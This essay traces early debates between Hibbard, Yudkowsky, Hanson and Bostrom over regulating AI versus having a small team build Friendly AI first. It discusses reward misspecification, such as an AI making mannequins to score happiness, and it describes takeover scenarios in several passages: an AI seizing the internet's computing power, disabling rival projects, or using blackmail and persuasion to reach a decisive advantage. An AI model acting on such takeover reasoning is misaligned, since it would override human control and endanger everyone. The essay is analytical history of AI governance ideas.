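Hibbard wanted experts in human behaviour, rather than programmers, to teach an AI what happiness is. They would train an algorithm to recognise it in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would learn to do whatever produced more of it. Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy this standard with a euphoric drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the AI would behave well as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight, so tests on a weak AI would not reveal the danger.

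Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world and learn from it that people's long-term happiness comes from things like family, freedom and meaningful work. He used himself as an example, saying that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), he added that it was absurd to think people could recognise happy humans more accurately than a superintelligent machine could.

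But Yudkowsky had not suggested that the AI would be confused. A better model of the world helps an AI get more of whatever it is trained to pursue, but does not make it pursue what its designers meant. It could know that dolls are not people and still make them if the dolls scored higher. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, made the same point when he told Hibbard that "capability does not imply motivation" in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012).

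Yudkowsky was right that Hibbard's happiness standard was dangerous. Hibbard's law would have required every powerful learning machine to have that goal, and inspectors would have certified the result. A bad standard can be worse than none, because it makes everyone fail in the same way. This supports Yudkowsky's view that legislators could not prescribe a safe design, but it does not count against the limits on chips. In the passages Hibbard preserved from this stage of the argument, Yudkowsky attacked the happiness standard and the competence of Congress but did not mention the chip limits.

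Yudkowsky wrote that if he were given to trying to pass regulations, "which I'm not", he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture. Hibbard retorted that this would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence. Yudkowsky's remark was partly a jibe, but it shows that he could identify a design he thought fatal even though he could not yet describe a safe one, and a government could, in principle, act on that kind of knowledge.

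Hibbard later moved away from the simple standard. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), he proposed that AIs learn human values statistically, because nobody could adequately write them down as rules, and he discussed how an AI might corrupt the source of its own rewards. He credited Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warning that AIs could cause harm by following simple instructions, and he listed MIRI as one of his two affiliations. In a chapter on politics, he still argued that the developers of advanced AI represent all future humans and should be open about their work.

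### Democracy

In his other response to the draft, on 29 May, Yudkowsky wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy" and called Congress dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He thought that people who felt they had the voters' authority behind them would lack the humility to survive the Singularity. Another participant, Samantha Atkins, complained that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map, and concluded that the public did not deserve Hibbard's faith.

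Hibbard took all this as contempt for ordinary people. He said it reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, and warned that such movements always cause misery once they have power. That was harsh on Yudkowsky, who had also written that no single civilisation should impose its morality on the next billion years. Yudkowsky also had a fair point about competence, since winning an election does not give anyone the knowledge to build a safe AI. But Hibbard was mainly arguing about who had the right to decide, which Yudkowsky's criticisms of Congress do not address. Hibbard thought that people who wanted a safe Singularity for humanity should respect humanity enough to ask for its consent.

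These remarks support the idea that distrust of government was a separate cause of the neglect, since nothing in them depends on a hard takeoff. Hibbard does not fit that explanation well, because his beliefs about the technology outweighed his distrust of government. In his 2014 book he described his political instincts as "somewhat libertarian", but said he had set them aside because competition between powerful AIs might be dangerous.

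By 2012 the two sides were closer. Hibbard told Muehlhauser that he worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that learned its rich owners' values and served only those owners. He therefore thought the political problems of AI were harder than the technical ones. Muehlhauser was unsure which were harder, and doubted that the public could make wise decisions about AI even if educated. He suggested that governments might slow AI down by treating superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but worried that this could start an arms race.

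### From a regulation to a political movement

Hibbard's 2005 essay concentrated on building support for regulation. He wrote that special interests usually decide policy when the public is not paying attention, so the essential task was to educate people about intelligent machines and create a broad movement to regulate their design. He thought the movement could learn from the environmental and consumer-safety movements and from treaties against chemical and biological weapons. He also wanted public money for research, to help regulated projects outcompete any outlaw ones, and treaties to spread the rules and the benefits.

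He looked for places where AI was already relevant to ordinary politics. One was the US pension system, whose trustees made 75-year projections. They expected annual productivity growth to fall from 2.8 per cent to 1.6 per cent by 2013 and stay there, while well-known AI researchers expected machines to take over most work. He suggested that politicians might avoid the subject for fear of ridicule, or might not know about it. This fits the view that governance was hard to pursue partly because there were so few examples of AI to point to.

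Hibbard still called the speed of takeoff a critical question, and admitted that a very fast one might leave the public no time to form a policy. He hoped that technical problems would cause delays, and that a superintelligent machine would have to learn through long contact with people, which would be hard to hide. But he now wanted to start the movement urgently. This partly repairs the weakness in his 2003 position, because a movement that already exists when the first alarming machines appear can act much sooner than one that has yet to form. In December 2005 he complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) that Yudkowsky's newer theory also discounted politics before the Singularity.

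Hibbard was right about where powerful AI would come from. The leading systems of the 2020s ran on computers that cost companies billions of dollars, and hundreds of millions of people talked with them. AI also advanced in public over years, though a much faster stage could still come. But he was too confident about the politics. In 2003 he predicted that governments would be no more likely to allow unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power, but companies released these systems under far lighter rules than those for nuclear plants.

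Hibbard found few allies among the people discussing the Singularity in 2006. On 10 May, in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006), he complained that an upcoming conference had no speaker who would argue for regulating AI. He noted that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had advocated regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology but was pessimistic about regulating AI, on the grounds that a greater intelligence would always get around a lesser one's measures. Bostrom had also written about regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology, but Hibbard knew of no work in which Bostrom advocated regulating AI. General dislike of government cannot easily explain this pattern, since Kurzweil, at least, had a reason that applied only to AI.

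Later that day Hibbard sent the organisers *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006). He asked whether the Institute intended to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments had time to react and, if not, how anyone would enforce the Institute's design except through government. Hibbard thought the takeover very unlikely, but he had found a gap in the Institute's position. Building a Friendly AI does not stop anyone else from building an unfriendly one, so either the AI or some human authority has to prevent that. The much later post *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* describes nearly the same choice. Either the first safe AI does something drastic, such as melting all the processors that other AIs would need, or governments regulate hardware and data worldwide.

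## The 2006 argument for local action over political movements

Hibbard had asked how one Friendly AI would protect people from the unfriendly AIs that others might build. Less than four months later, Yudkowsky (2006) offered an answer in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a draft dated 31 August. Oxford University Press published it two years later as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). The chapter explains, more systematically than Yudkowsky's earlier writings, why a small group should try to build the first AI well instead of campaigning politically. The Singularity Institute still recommended it in 2010 as a general overview of the risk.

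Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, because a lone defector or a small group can defeat it with catastrophic results. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the member states of the United Nations, to behave in a particular way. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to accomplish a specific task. His argument for acting locally has seven steps:

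1. Unanimous strategies are unworkable, though people keep proposing them.
2. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work, but they take decades, enormous effort and some luck. Local strategies are ordinarily more plausible, because it is much easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to push through a global political change.
3. A majoritarian strategy for AI works only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. Whether a defector can do so is a natural fact about AI, and people cannot decide it.
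4. Sharp jumps in intelligence are likely. The first AI to pass some threshold may therefore be able to wipe out humanity or, if it is Friendly, to protect it.
5. If so, a plan that relies on the majority fails catastrophically, while a single Friendly AI is enough as long as it comes first.
6. If no sharp jump comes, people can switch to making most AIs Friendly, and the earlier technical work will still help.
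7. The best plan is therefore to make sure that the first AI is Friendly.

Yudkowsky applied the same classes to technology policy, writing that speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting one tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy. He wanted people to ask how far they could realistically speed up or slow down a technology, and which technologies should come first, instead of whether to develop a technology at all. He counted anything that increased computing power as a net harm, and joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. But by his classification, holding back the chip industry would have needed a majority, while a small group could work on Friendly AI on its own.

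This argument overstates how hard a halt has to be. A ban needs everyone's consent only if it can't be enforced, and a majority can enforce it if they can keep the people it restrains from getting what they would need to break it. Yudkowsky later supported a worldwide halt.

The third step has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky treated the destructive power of a single AI as something human decisions cannot alter, like the speed of light. That may be true of an AI that already exists, but whether a defector can build one depends on chips, money and inspectors, and people make decisions about those. He addressed this in a separate section on hardware, writing that "the raw materials for AI are already everywhere", even in dishwashers, and that only missing knowledge kept people out of danger. He asked readers to imagine that lumps of enriched uranium had powered cars and ships before anyone thought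 of the chain reaction. So the case against political action still depended on cheap hardware, as it had in 2001.

His attitude to regulation had softened, however, since the plan of 2000. He now wrote that he would not argue for restricting the use of supercomputers in AI research, since the benefit was dubious and the whole AI community would fight it. But he would not put much effort into opposing such a restriction either, as he did not expect "the good guys" to need supercomputers. Because he no longer thought that such a law would do his own side much harm, his theory of AI explains his neglect of governance at this time better than hostility to government does.

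### What makes a local strategy sufficient

Which strategy can work depends on how powerful the first AI is and on what Friendly AIs can do about unfriendly ones. Yudkowsky described four cases.

| Assumptions about AI | Strategy |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones. | Majoritarian |
| The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and one Friendly AI, together with human institutions, can fend off any number of unfriendly ones. | Local and easy |
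| The first AI past some key threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly. If it is Friendly, it can stop hostile AIs or find some other way to keep people safe. | Local and difficult |
| One AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly AIs, and no AI can stop researchers from building one AI after another. | Unanimous, and so impossible |

Yudkowsky thought legislation could help in the majoritarian case. It could require researchers to report publicly how they planned to keep their AIs Friendly, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. Such laws would not prevent every mistake, but they might not need to, because most researchers would not want to build an unfriendly AI and would copy one another's successes. He compared this case to the world before nuclear and biological weapons, when a defector could do damage but not destroy everyone.

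Yudkowsky compared the impossible case to people dealing cards from a deck until they eventually turn up the ace of clubs. His assumptions covered only whether an AI could stop the dealing, not whether a government could. Hibbard had proposed government control three years earlier, using certified chips and inspectors. If governments can control who builds AI, some of the worlds Yudkowsky considered hopeless become majoritarian ones.

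He thought the difficult local case was the most likely. He called it a first-mover effect, meaning that the outcome for humanity depends mainly on the first mind to pass a key threshold of intelligence. He gave three examples. In the first, an AI improves itself to superintelligence within weeks, and there are too few rival projects for any to catch up in time. In the second, two AIs are almost level, but one works out how proteins fold three days before the other and gets nanotechnology six hours before it, which is long enough to disable its rival. In the third, an AI takes over the internet's computing power, keeps other AIs out, and then holds back their builders through economic domination, blackmail or persuasion.

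The last example does not obviously require a hard takeoff. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, the reviewer found some of the chapter's claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible, but thought the argument needed only an important first-mover advantage, which depended weakly on speed. Refuting the hard takeoff would therefore not refute the argument. But a slower first mover would weaken the argument for ignoring governments, though not necessarily the argument for being first.

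Yudkowsky's most detailed support for sharp jumps was an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The physicists had added uranium and graphite slowly, layer by layer. A chain reaction dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, and grows if it causes more than one. Fermi's pile reached an average of 1.0006. A generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so there were about 1,200 generations in two minutes. Since 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is about two, the intensity doubled every two minutes. Without the small share of neutrons that arrive several seconds late, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

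In the same way, Yudkowsky wrote, an AI whose every improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements is very different from one whose every improvement leads to 1.0006. Steady work by programmers could therefore end in a sudden leap. The analogy shows that this can happen, but it gives no reason to think that the number for AI will stay above one, since later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones. It is also an odd model for a world in which politics does not matter. The reaction was too fast for any committee to manage, but the US government funded the project and controlled what happened next.

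Hibbard's plan for a government project had already combined a decisive first AI with regulation. Yudkowsky's classes make this combination easy to miss because they use one scale to count both those who must act politically and those who must build AI carefully. A majority in a single legislature could, in principle, bring about a local success.

### What a hundred million dollars buys

The chapter's comparison between a hundred million dollars and global political change is unfair to politics because it sets one strategy's starting resources against the other's end result. Yudkowsky should have compared spending a hundred million dollars on Friendly AI with spending the same sum on a political campaign, or the chance of getting Friendly AI right with the chance of getting a treaty. He conceded that a first-mover effect "invokes a technical challenge of extreme difficulty", because somebody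 has to succeed on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

If a careful group can easily raise money, so can a careless one. Elsewhere in the chapter, Yudkowsky imagined that a sharp jump could happen if, for example, a promising prototype attracted another $100 million in venture capital, enough to buy a thousand times as much computing power. So if local action is cheap, there are many possible first movers, and the careful group has to beat them all.

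Yudkowsky warned that history books record the political movements that had an effect and leave out the great majority that did not. He told readers not to bother with a majoritarian strategy unless they were willing to give their whole lives to it, and said that even one life would not be enough. This is sensible advice, but history books are just as selective about research projects. One good example in the chapter is the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, in which four scientists expected ten people to make a significant advance in AI in one summer. Yudkowsky called that confidence a genuine mistake. He applied the lesson less strictly to the plan for a small team to build a Friendly AI than to the Dartmouth scientists or would-be campaigners.

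### Testing the hedge

Yudkowsky called a sharp jump "the dominant probability" but did not claim to be certain of it, and he declined to give narrow confidence intervals. He hedged by reusing his bridge comparison from 2001, arguing that an AI safe enough for a sharp jump should also be safe without one, while a plan made for slow AI fails if the jump comes. He concluded that the technical effort "should leave us better off, not worse" in either case.

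That is a low standard, because technical work could leave everyone better off than doing nothing and still be a worse choice than political work. A small calculation with purely illustrative numbers shows what the hedge requires. Suppose a group must choose which kind of work to do first, and the results are measured in percentage points added to humanity's chance of survival.

Suppose a group must choose whether to start with technical or political work. Early technical work adds 10 points if AI progress jumps sharply and 4 if it is gradual. Early political work adds 1 point if there is a jump and 12 if progress is gradual. If there is a jump, the group has no time for the work it put off. If progress is gradual, the group can do that work later, but it adds only half as many points.

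| | Sharp jump | Gradual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work first | 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Political work first | 1 | 12 + 2 = 14 |

Starting with technical work is worth 10 points whatever the probability *p* of a sharp jump, while starting with political work is worth 14 − 13*p* points. The two are equal when *p* is 4/13, or about 31 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of a jump at 70 per cent should start with technical work, because starting with politics is then worth only 4.9 points. At 20 per cent, they should start with politics. Changing a single input moves the 31 per cent threshold.

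| Change to the starting numbers | Technical work first is better if the chance of a jump is above |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Political work loses nothing by starting late | 0% (it always wins) |
| Political work is worthless if it starts late | 53% |
| Technical work is worthless if progress is gradual | 40% |
| Early political work adds 6 points in a jump, instead of 1 | 50% |
| Technical work adds only 2 points in a jump, instead of 10 | 80% |
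| Early political work adds 11 points in a jump | No probability is high enough |

The obvious weakness is the late start. Yudkowsky himself said that a movement needs decades, and people who wait until they can see that AI is advancing gradually may have only a few years left. He could reply that most AI builders would gladly copy a method that worked, so the switch would need less politics than a mass movement. Even if the late start made the political work useless, on these numbers his conclusion would hold as long as he thinks a jump is a little more likely than not.

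The argument depends more heavily on two other assumptions about what happens if AI capability jumps suddenly. The first is that a small group can substantially improve the odds of getting an AI right on the first try. If it can improve them very little, technical work loses most of its advantage in the scenario it is meant for. The second is that political work done beforehand would not matter in a jump. Such work might help, for example, to find the leading project and make it stop, but Yudkowsky assumed that it could not because he thought AI needed so little hardware. Someone could agree with him about the speed of takeoff and still reject his strategy because they doubted either assumption.

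The technical work might also not apply if AI developed gradually. Yudkowsky thought neural networks were too opaque for Friendly AI, and his nightmare was a set of powerful, public techniques that could produce AI but could not be made Friendly without redoing decades of research. Companies did build the leading systems of the 2020s from neural networks, so technical work on a different kind of AI might not help make them safe.

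The calculation also does not justify giving politics almost nothing. Suppose the group that favours technical work spends a tenth of its effort on politics from the start, and that this keeps enough of a movement alive to raise the value of later political work from 6 points to 10. The group then gets 9 points in a jump and 13.6 without one. This split is better than purely technical work unless the chance of a jump is above about 78 per cent. The first people to work on a neglected problem often achieve more than the hundredth, so this hedge is attractive even to someone who expects a jump. A group with two or three staff may reasonably specialise because its budget is small, but that does not explain why a whole community would make the same choice.

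### The treaty argument of 2010

In "Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence", the Institute's short statement of its aims, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that they expected a restrictive global treaty to be difficult to enforce because AI offered competitive advantages and possible benefits, such as eradicating diseases and averting nuclear risks. They gave this as their reason for focusing on Friendly AI.

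This argument is about incentives and does not depend on a small team or a fast takeoff. A large country developing AI slowly and openly would also be tempted to break a treaty, so the objection would still apply after the small-team scenario had lost its appeal. But a treaty that is "difficult to enforce" is not necessarily useless, and the Institute knew that Friendly AI was difficult too. The paper does not estimate how much delay an imperfect treaty might achieve.

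The same paper also contains the beginnings of a case for governance. It says that society as a whole ultimately deals with major technological risks, and warns that "the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed" might win an arms race. This is a serious problem for the local strategy, because an arms race takes away the time a team needs to be careful. Even a group that intends to build the first AI has reason to want an agreement that slows its rivals.

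They also recommended concentrating on work "whose benefits will compound over time". They applied this mainly to research, but a political movement also compounds, as early members recruit later ones. By that standard, a movement should have been one of the first things to start.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson, the economist from the Extropians list, challenged the premise of the local strategy. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued over the speed and concentration of an AI takeoff in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked why anyone who doubted that UberTool could do this should believe that a small AI team could.

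Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It was hard to imagine a group with a better head start, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

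If AI is like that, no small team can do the job alone, and it matters what the rest of the community does. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not fed back strongly enough into their own improvement, whereas an AI's output could become part of the AI itself. The difference is real, because people still had to do the thinking in Engelbart's laboratory. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should gain more from past successes than human teams with tools. One failed project cannot settle the matter, but the field later progressed through many laboratories and published papers, which looked more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's.

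Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the winner of a technological competition pulls ahead of the rest. Differences in resources widen the gap, as do designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Information leaks, shared standards and dependence on other firms for supplies narrow it. Laws can widen the gap by stopping competitors from sharing what they know, or narrow it through antitrust action that stops a few of them from winning too much. Hanson concluded that anyone who fears that one competitor will dominate should promote whatever narrows the gap, a recommendation that did not obviously fit any of Yudkowsky's classes.

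Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and proposed more, including binding compacts to share the proceeds of risky projects. He noted that limits on anyone's power would depend on how well and how quickly people could monitor and enforce them. But he described these as matters that other people focused on, and he gave most of his own attention to self-improvement because he thought it would overwhelm the other factors. The two men therefore agreed that institutions could affect how concentrated AI power became, but disagreed about whether the effect would be large enough to matter.

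On 29 November Hanson warned against talking about AI as a race that one side must win outright. He called such a race a "total tech war" and argued that expecting one can bring it about, because each group that expects the others to fight for total victory must refuse to share, which gives the others reason to do the same. He pointed out that most conflicts take place within systems of peace and property, where winners seldom do others much harm. He hoped that firms with a breakthrough would seek profits for their shareholders and let themselves depend on one another. He was partly responding to a comment by Carl Shulman, who had argued that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would nationalise a private firm about to win such a race.

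Yudkowsky found the phrase inflammatory and said he would call the situation "winner take all". He distinguished three kinds of technology. With the first, nobody can dominate even if nobody shares. With the second, one participant will pull ahead unless they share, and only in this case can expecting a war bring one about. With the third, one participant will eventually make a discovery that allows it to take over the world, whether or not they have shared. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged to the second group and AI to the third. He said an unfriendly AI would take over the universe if doing so got it 1,000 units of what it wanted and trading got it only 10.

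The reply is right about the AI's choice, if an AI ever has one, because property law would not restrain a machine that could safely ignore it. But Hanson was asking why AI should be so much more decisive than any earlier technology, and the payoffs are based on the assumption that it is. He told Yudkowsky he was still waiting for the core argument. Even on Yudkowsky's account, promoting sharing would have been worth some effort in case AI fell in the middle group, where sharing prevents domination and careless talk about winning makes domination more likely.

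Hanson's alternative did not call for regulation, though. He complained that governments had wasted much money on technological races and did "a lousy job" of guessing which ones they could win. Because he did not believe the small-team scenario, he cared about trade, property and shared standards, but he did not suggest a new agency for AI. Rejecting the scenario made institutions important again, but it left open which ones to trust.

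The next day Yudkowsky described what he would do if he were wrong and minds could not improve themselves quickly enough to take over. He would try to have uploaded human minds set up a central "Constitutional operating system", controlled by majority vote, to stop their descendants from fighting over the universe's resources or torturing one another in private. This fallback was majoritarian, as promised in the 2006 chapter, but the voters would be uploads. He did not say what the governments of 2008 should do in the meantime.

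## The singleton: one powerful AI in place of agreement between states

The voting system that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 for keeping the peace among uploaded minds would have been a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single agency in charge. Bostrom used the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) and defined the agency by two powers in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

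A singleton could equally be a democratic world republic, a reformed United Nations, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It could also be a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow such a code and can spot those who don't, everyone else has an incentive to join. If the code is also strict enough to coordinate the whole of society, Bostrom counts the code and its followers as one agency. He stressed that people inside a singleton could live as differently from one another as the citizens of a liberal democracy do.

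Bostrom first used the concept to address a problem about evolution. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004), he imagined uploaded minds that can copy themselves at will. Those that give up friendship, play and perhaps consciousness get more work done and gradually crowd out the rest. One country could tax them and subsidise the others, but it would then produce less than its rivals and lose ground to them. Only an agency with no outside competitors could sustain such a policy. The 2005 note added more familiar problems, including arms races, a wasteful rush to colonise space, and the extreme inequality that might follow if one state or group gained a decisive technological lead.

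### How a singleton ends an arms race

Suppose two equally strong states must each decide whether to build a new weapon. The payoffs below are purely illustrative, with state A's first.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A is one point better off if it builds, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore build and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had built. Exchanging promises does not help, because each state still gains a point by breaking its word.

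If an agency above both states takes 2 points from any state that builds, a state that builds alone gets 2 points instead of 4, and if both build they get −1 each. Refraining is then better by one point whatever the other state does. If inspectors catch only half of all violators, the penalty has to be more than 2 points for refraining to remain the better choice.

A penalty does less to stop a war that is about to start, because a state that expects to be destroyed tomorrow won't care about a fine next year. Bostrom distinguished arms race instability, in which every competitor has an overwhelming incentive to escalate, from crisis instability, in which each has an overwhelming incentive to strike first. He cited an argument that nanotechnology would be worse than nuclear weapons on both counts. A singleton could deal with crisis instability as well, by disarming both sides.

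The example also shows that enforcement ends the race. A treaty with good inspectors and a credible penalty would work just as well for this one weapon, but the other members would have to punish a violator who may already be better armed than they are. A singleton is by definition strong enough to punish any violator, so the concept describes a solution without explaining how anyone could reach it peacefully.

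### Coordination after the breakthrough

Technology was one way to reach a singleton. Bostrom thought this outcome was plausible if a single agency gained a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology, since it could use the lead to stop others from catching up. To someone who believed in the small-team scenario, this suggested that diplomacy could wait. States normally have to agree on an arrangement before anyone can enforce it, but in this scenario a team could build the AI without persuading any government, and the AI would then impose the peace that states had failed to negotiate.

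The alternatives to a powerful AI could also sound much worse. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a reference entry on a forum that Yudkowsky founded, says that an AGI could form a singleton after an intelligence explosion, but so could a world government equipped with mind control and social surveillance. It also says that a singleton might obliterate civilisation on coming to power.

Bostrom himself did not conclude that politics could wait, and one of his reasons for wanting a singleton supports political work before the breakthrough. He wanted it to prevent a small group from gaining a decisive lead and using that lead against everyone else. He noted that such a group might itself become a singleton, and that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

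Bostrom had also made political recommendations in 2002. He wanted countries to share the cost of reducing existential risks, and to move gradually from relying on their own strength to an international security system that could prevent arms races. If a country refused to join in regulating a technology that could destroy the biosphere, he thought others should first try persuasion and pressure, but that a powerful state or coalition would have to use force as a last resort, even a pre-emptive strike. His example was nanotechnology, and he expected states to act, not a private laboratory.

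Yet he wrote in a footnote that a million dollars would make a vast difference to research on existential risks but would be "like a drop in the ocean" if spent on furthering world peace. This fits the explanation that small budgets kept people away from politics, since the footnote's point applies however many people it takes to build an AGI. But a million dollars could also have paid for research on AI policy, which was at least as neglected as the rest of the subject.

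Leaving coordination until after the race also makes the race harder to stop. If whoever builds alone gets to rule the world, building alone is worth far more than 4 points. Suppose it is worth 10. An agency trying to keep the peace would then have to threaten a penalty of more than 7 points, when just over 1 point was enough before. As people come to expect more strongly that the winner will become a singleton, they have a greater need for an agreement before anyone wins, but that agreement also becomes harder to enforce.

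### Whose values the AI would serve

An AI that ruled the world would have to be given a purpose. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that it should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. He described this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become better people after growing up together for longer.

Yudkowsky began with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A respects Fred's decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. The AI would have to work out the volition of all humanity, including on moral questions that nobody yet knows how to ask. It would look for strong agreement among these extrapolated wishes instead of counting votes, so a firm wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a confused preference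 held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky meant this process only as a starting point, which could be rewritten, replaced or switched off if humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured that.

He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no bigger say than anyone else. To test whether his method was fair, he imagined exceptionally careful al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence and afraid of getting it wrong. He asked what advice he would give them, then followed the same advice himself. He could not expect them to build in his atheism, just as he would not agree to build in Islam, but he thought both sides could agree to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world.

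One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. If a project's AI will serve everybody equally, a rival gains little by seizing it, and states have much less to negotiate about. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether several careful projects would still find something to disagree about. But rivals would also have to believe that the AI was impartial. A foreign government could not easily tell whether an AI served humanity or its builders, and would have good reason to suspect that it served its builders. To reassure that government, the builders would have to let outsiders inspect their work, which would require something very like an arms control agreement.

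Yudkowsky did not pursue this, because he thought arguing about which goals to give an AI distracted people from the harder technical problem of giving it any particular goal. He described a team that would raise the money, recruit the people, solve the technical problems and start its AI before anyone else finished a cruder one. "To save the human species you must first ignore a hundred tempting distractions", he wrote, just after using politics as his example.

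### Hibbard's objection

In his December 2005 critique, Hibbard argued that under this advice the only route to safety was for the Singularity Institute to build AI before anyone else. He found that hard to imagine because its competitors included Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Even if the Institute succeeded, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. He said this had happened in 1977 to George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device.

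The precedent is weaker than Hibbard suggested, since he noted that the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress cryptography research. A government would also have to act before the takeoff was over. But the Institute published its plans and asked for donations, so officials who took it seriously would have had years to prepare.

Hibbard's better point was about what would happen if Yudkowsky's safeguards worked. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to fail visibly and safely, for example by shutting down, if humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate. Hibbard asked how that would prevent other people from building a superintelligence by another method. The world would then have neither a singleton nor a treaty, and anyone who had followed Yudkowsky's advice would not have prepared for this. A more cautious AI is also more likely to shut itself down, which makes it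 a less reliable substitute for political agreement.

Hibbard was less fair to Yudkowsky on another point. He took him to mean that well-meaning and evil designers were equally likely to produce an unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky's main argument was that well-intentioned researchers at universities and companies would probably build one long before terrorists did, and that nobody's intentions would matter until someone solved the technical problem. That is a reason to worry more about carelessness than malice, but a poor reason to ignore politics, since regulators can control a university or a company with millions of dollars in venture capital much more easily than a terrorist cell.

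### *Superintelligence* and the size of a decisive lead

In 2014 Bostrom brought these ideas to a much larger audience with his book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world completely. To gauge typical leads, he looked at six Cold War technologies, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, and found that the second superpower had followed the first by between one and 60 months. A takeoff that lasted days or weeks would usually be over before a rival could start its own, but if takeoff lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

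But Bostrom showed that a slower takeoff could also have a single winner. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from human level to what he called the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and then three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence in month 12. Its nearest rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15, so the leader has three months to disable the rival project before then.

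One of Bostrom's simple models gives an even more extreme result. An AI's ability doubles every 18 months while people do nearly all the work of improving it. After the crossover, the AI adds its own work to theirs and contributes more as it becomes more capable. Its ability next doubles in only 7.5 months and rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover. At that point, a rival six months behind on the same curve would be less than four times as capable as it was at the crossover. The curve assumes that improvements keep getting easier to find, and Bostrom offered it only as an illustration, since growth would slow near physical limits.

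If the first-mover effect can hold even in a takeoff lasting a year, governments would have a reason to act early and some time to do it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that even a large advantage would be decisive. In the comments on Katja Grace's post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If it became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times it would still account for only a modest share of world output. He thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal everyone else's without serious consequences. He thought one project was likely to gain a decisive advantage only if a rapid change surprised most of the world, and that clearer communication could make such a surprise less likely. If he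 was right, warning governments would make it harder for any one project to take over.

### Where Bostrom loosened the small-team picture

Bostrom thought a lone hacker or a small group might supply the last crucial idea, especially if most of the earlier work was public and an AI needed only a few basic principles. But he thought AI might equally require a very large research programme, and he distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The US military controlled the scientists, the government controlled the military, and the government answered to American voters, who made up about a tenth of the world's adults. If the people who control a project count towards its size, a project with a very small technical team could still be very large.

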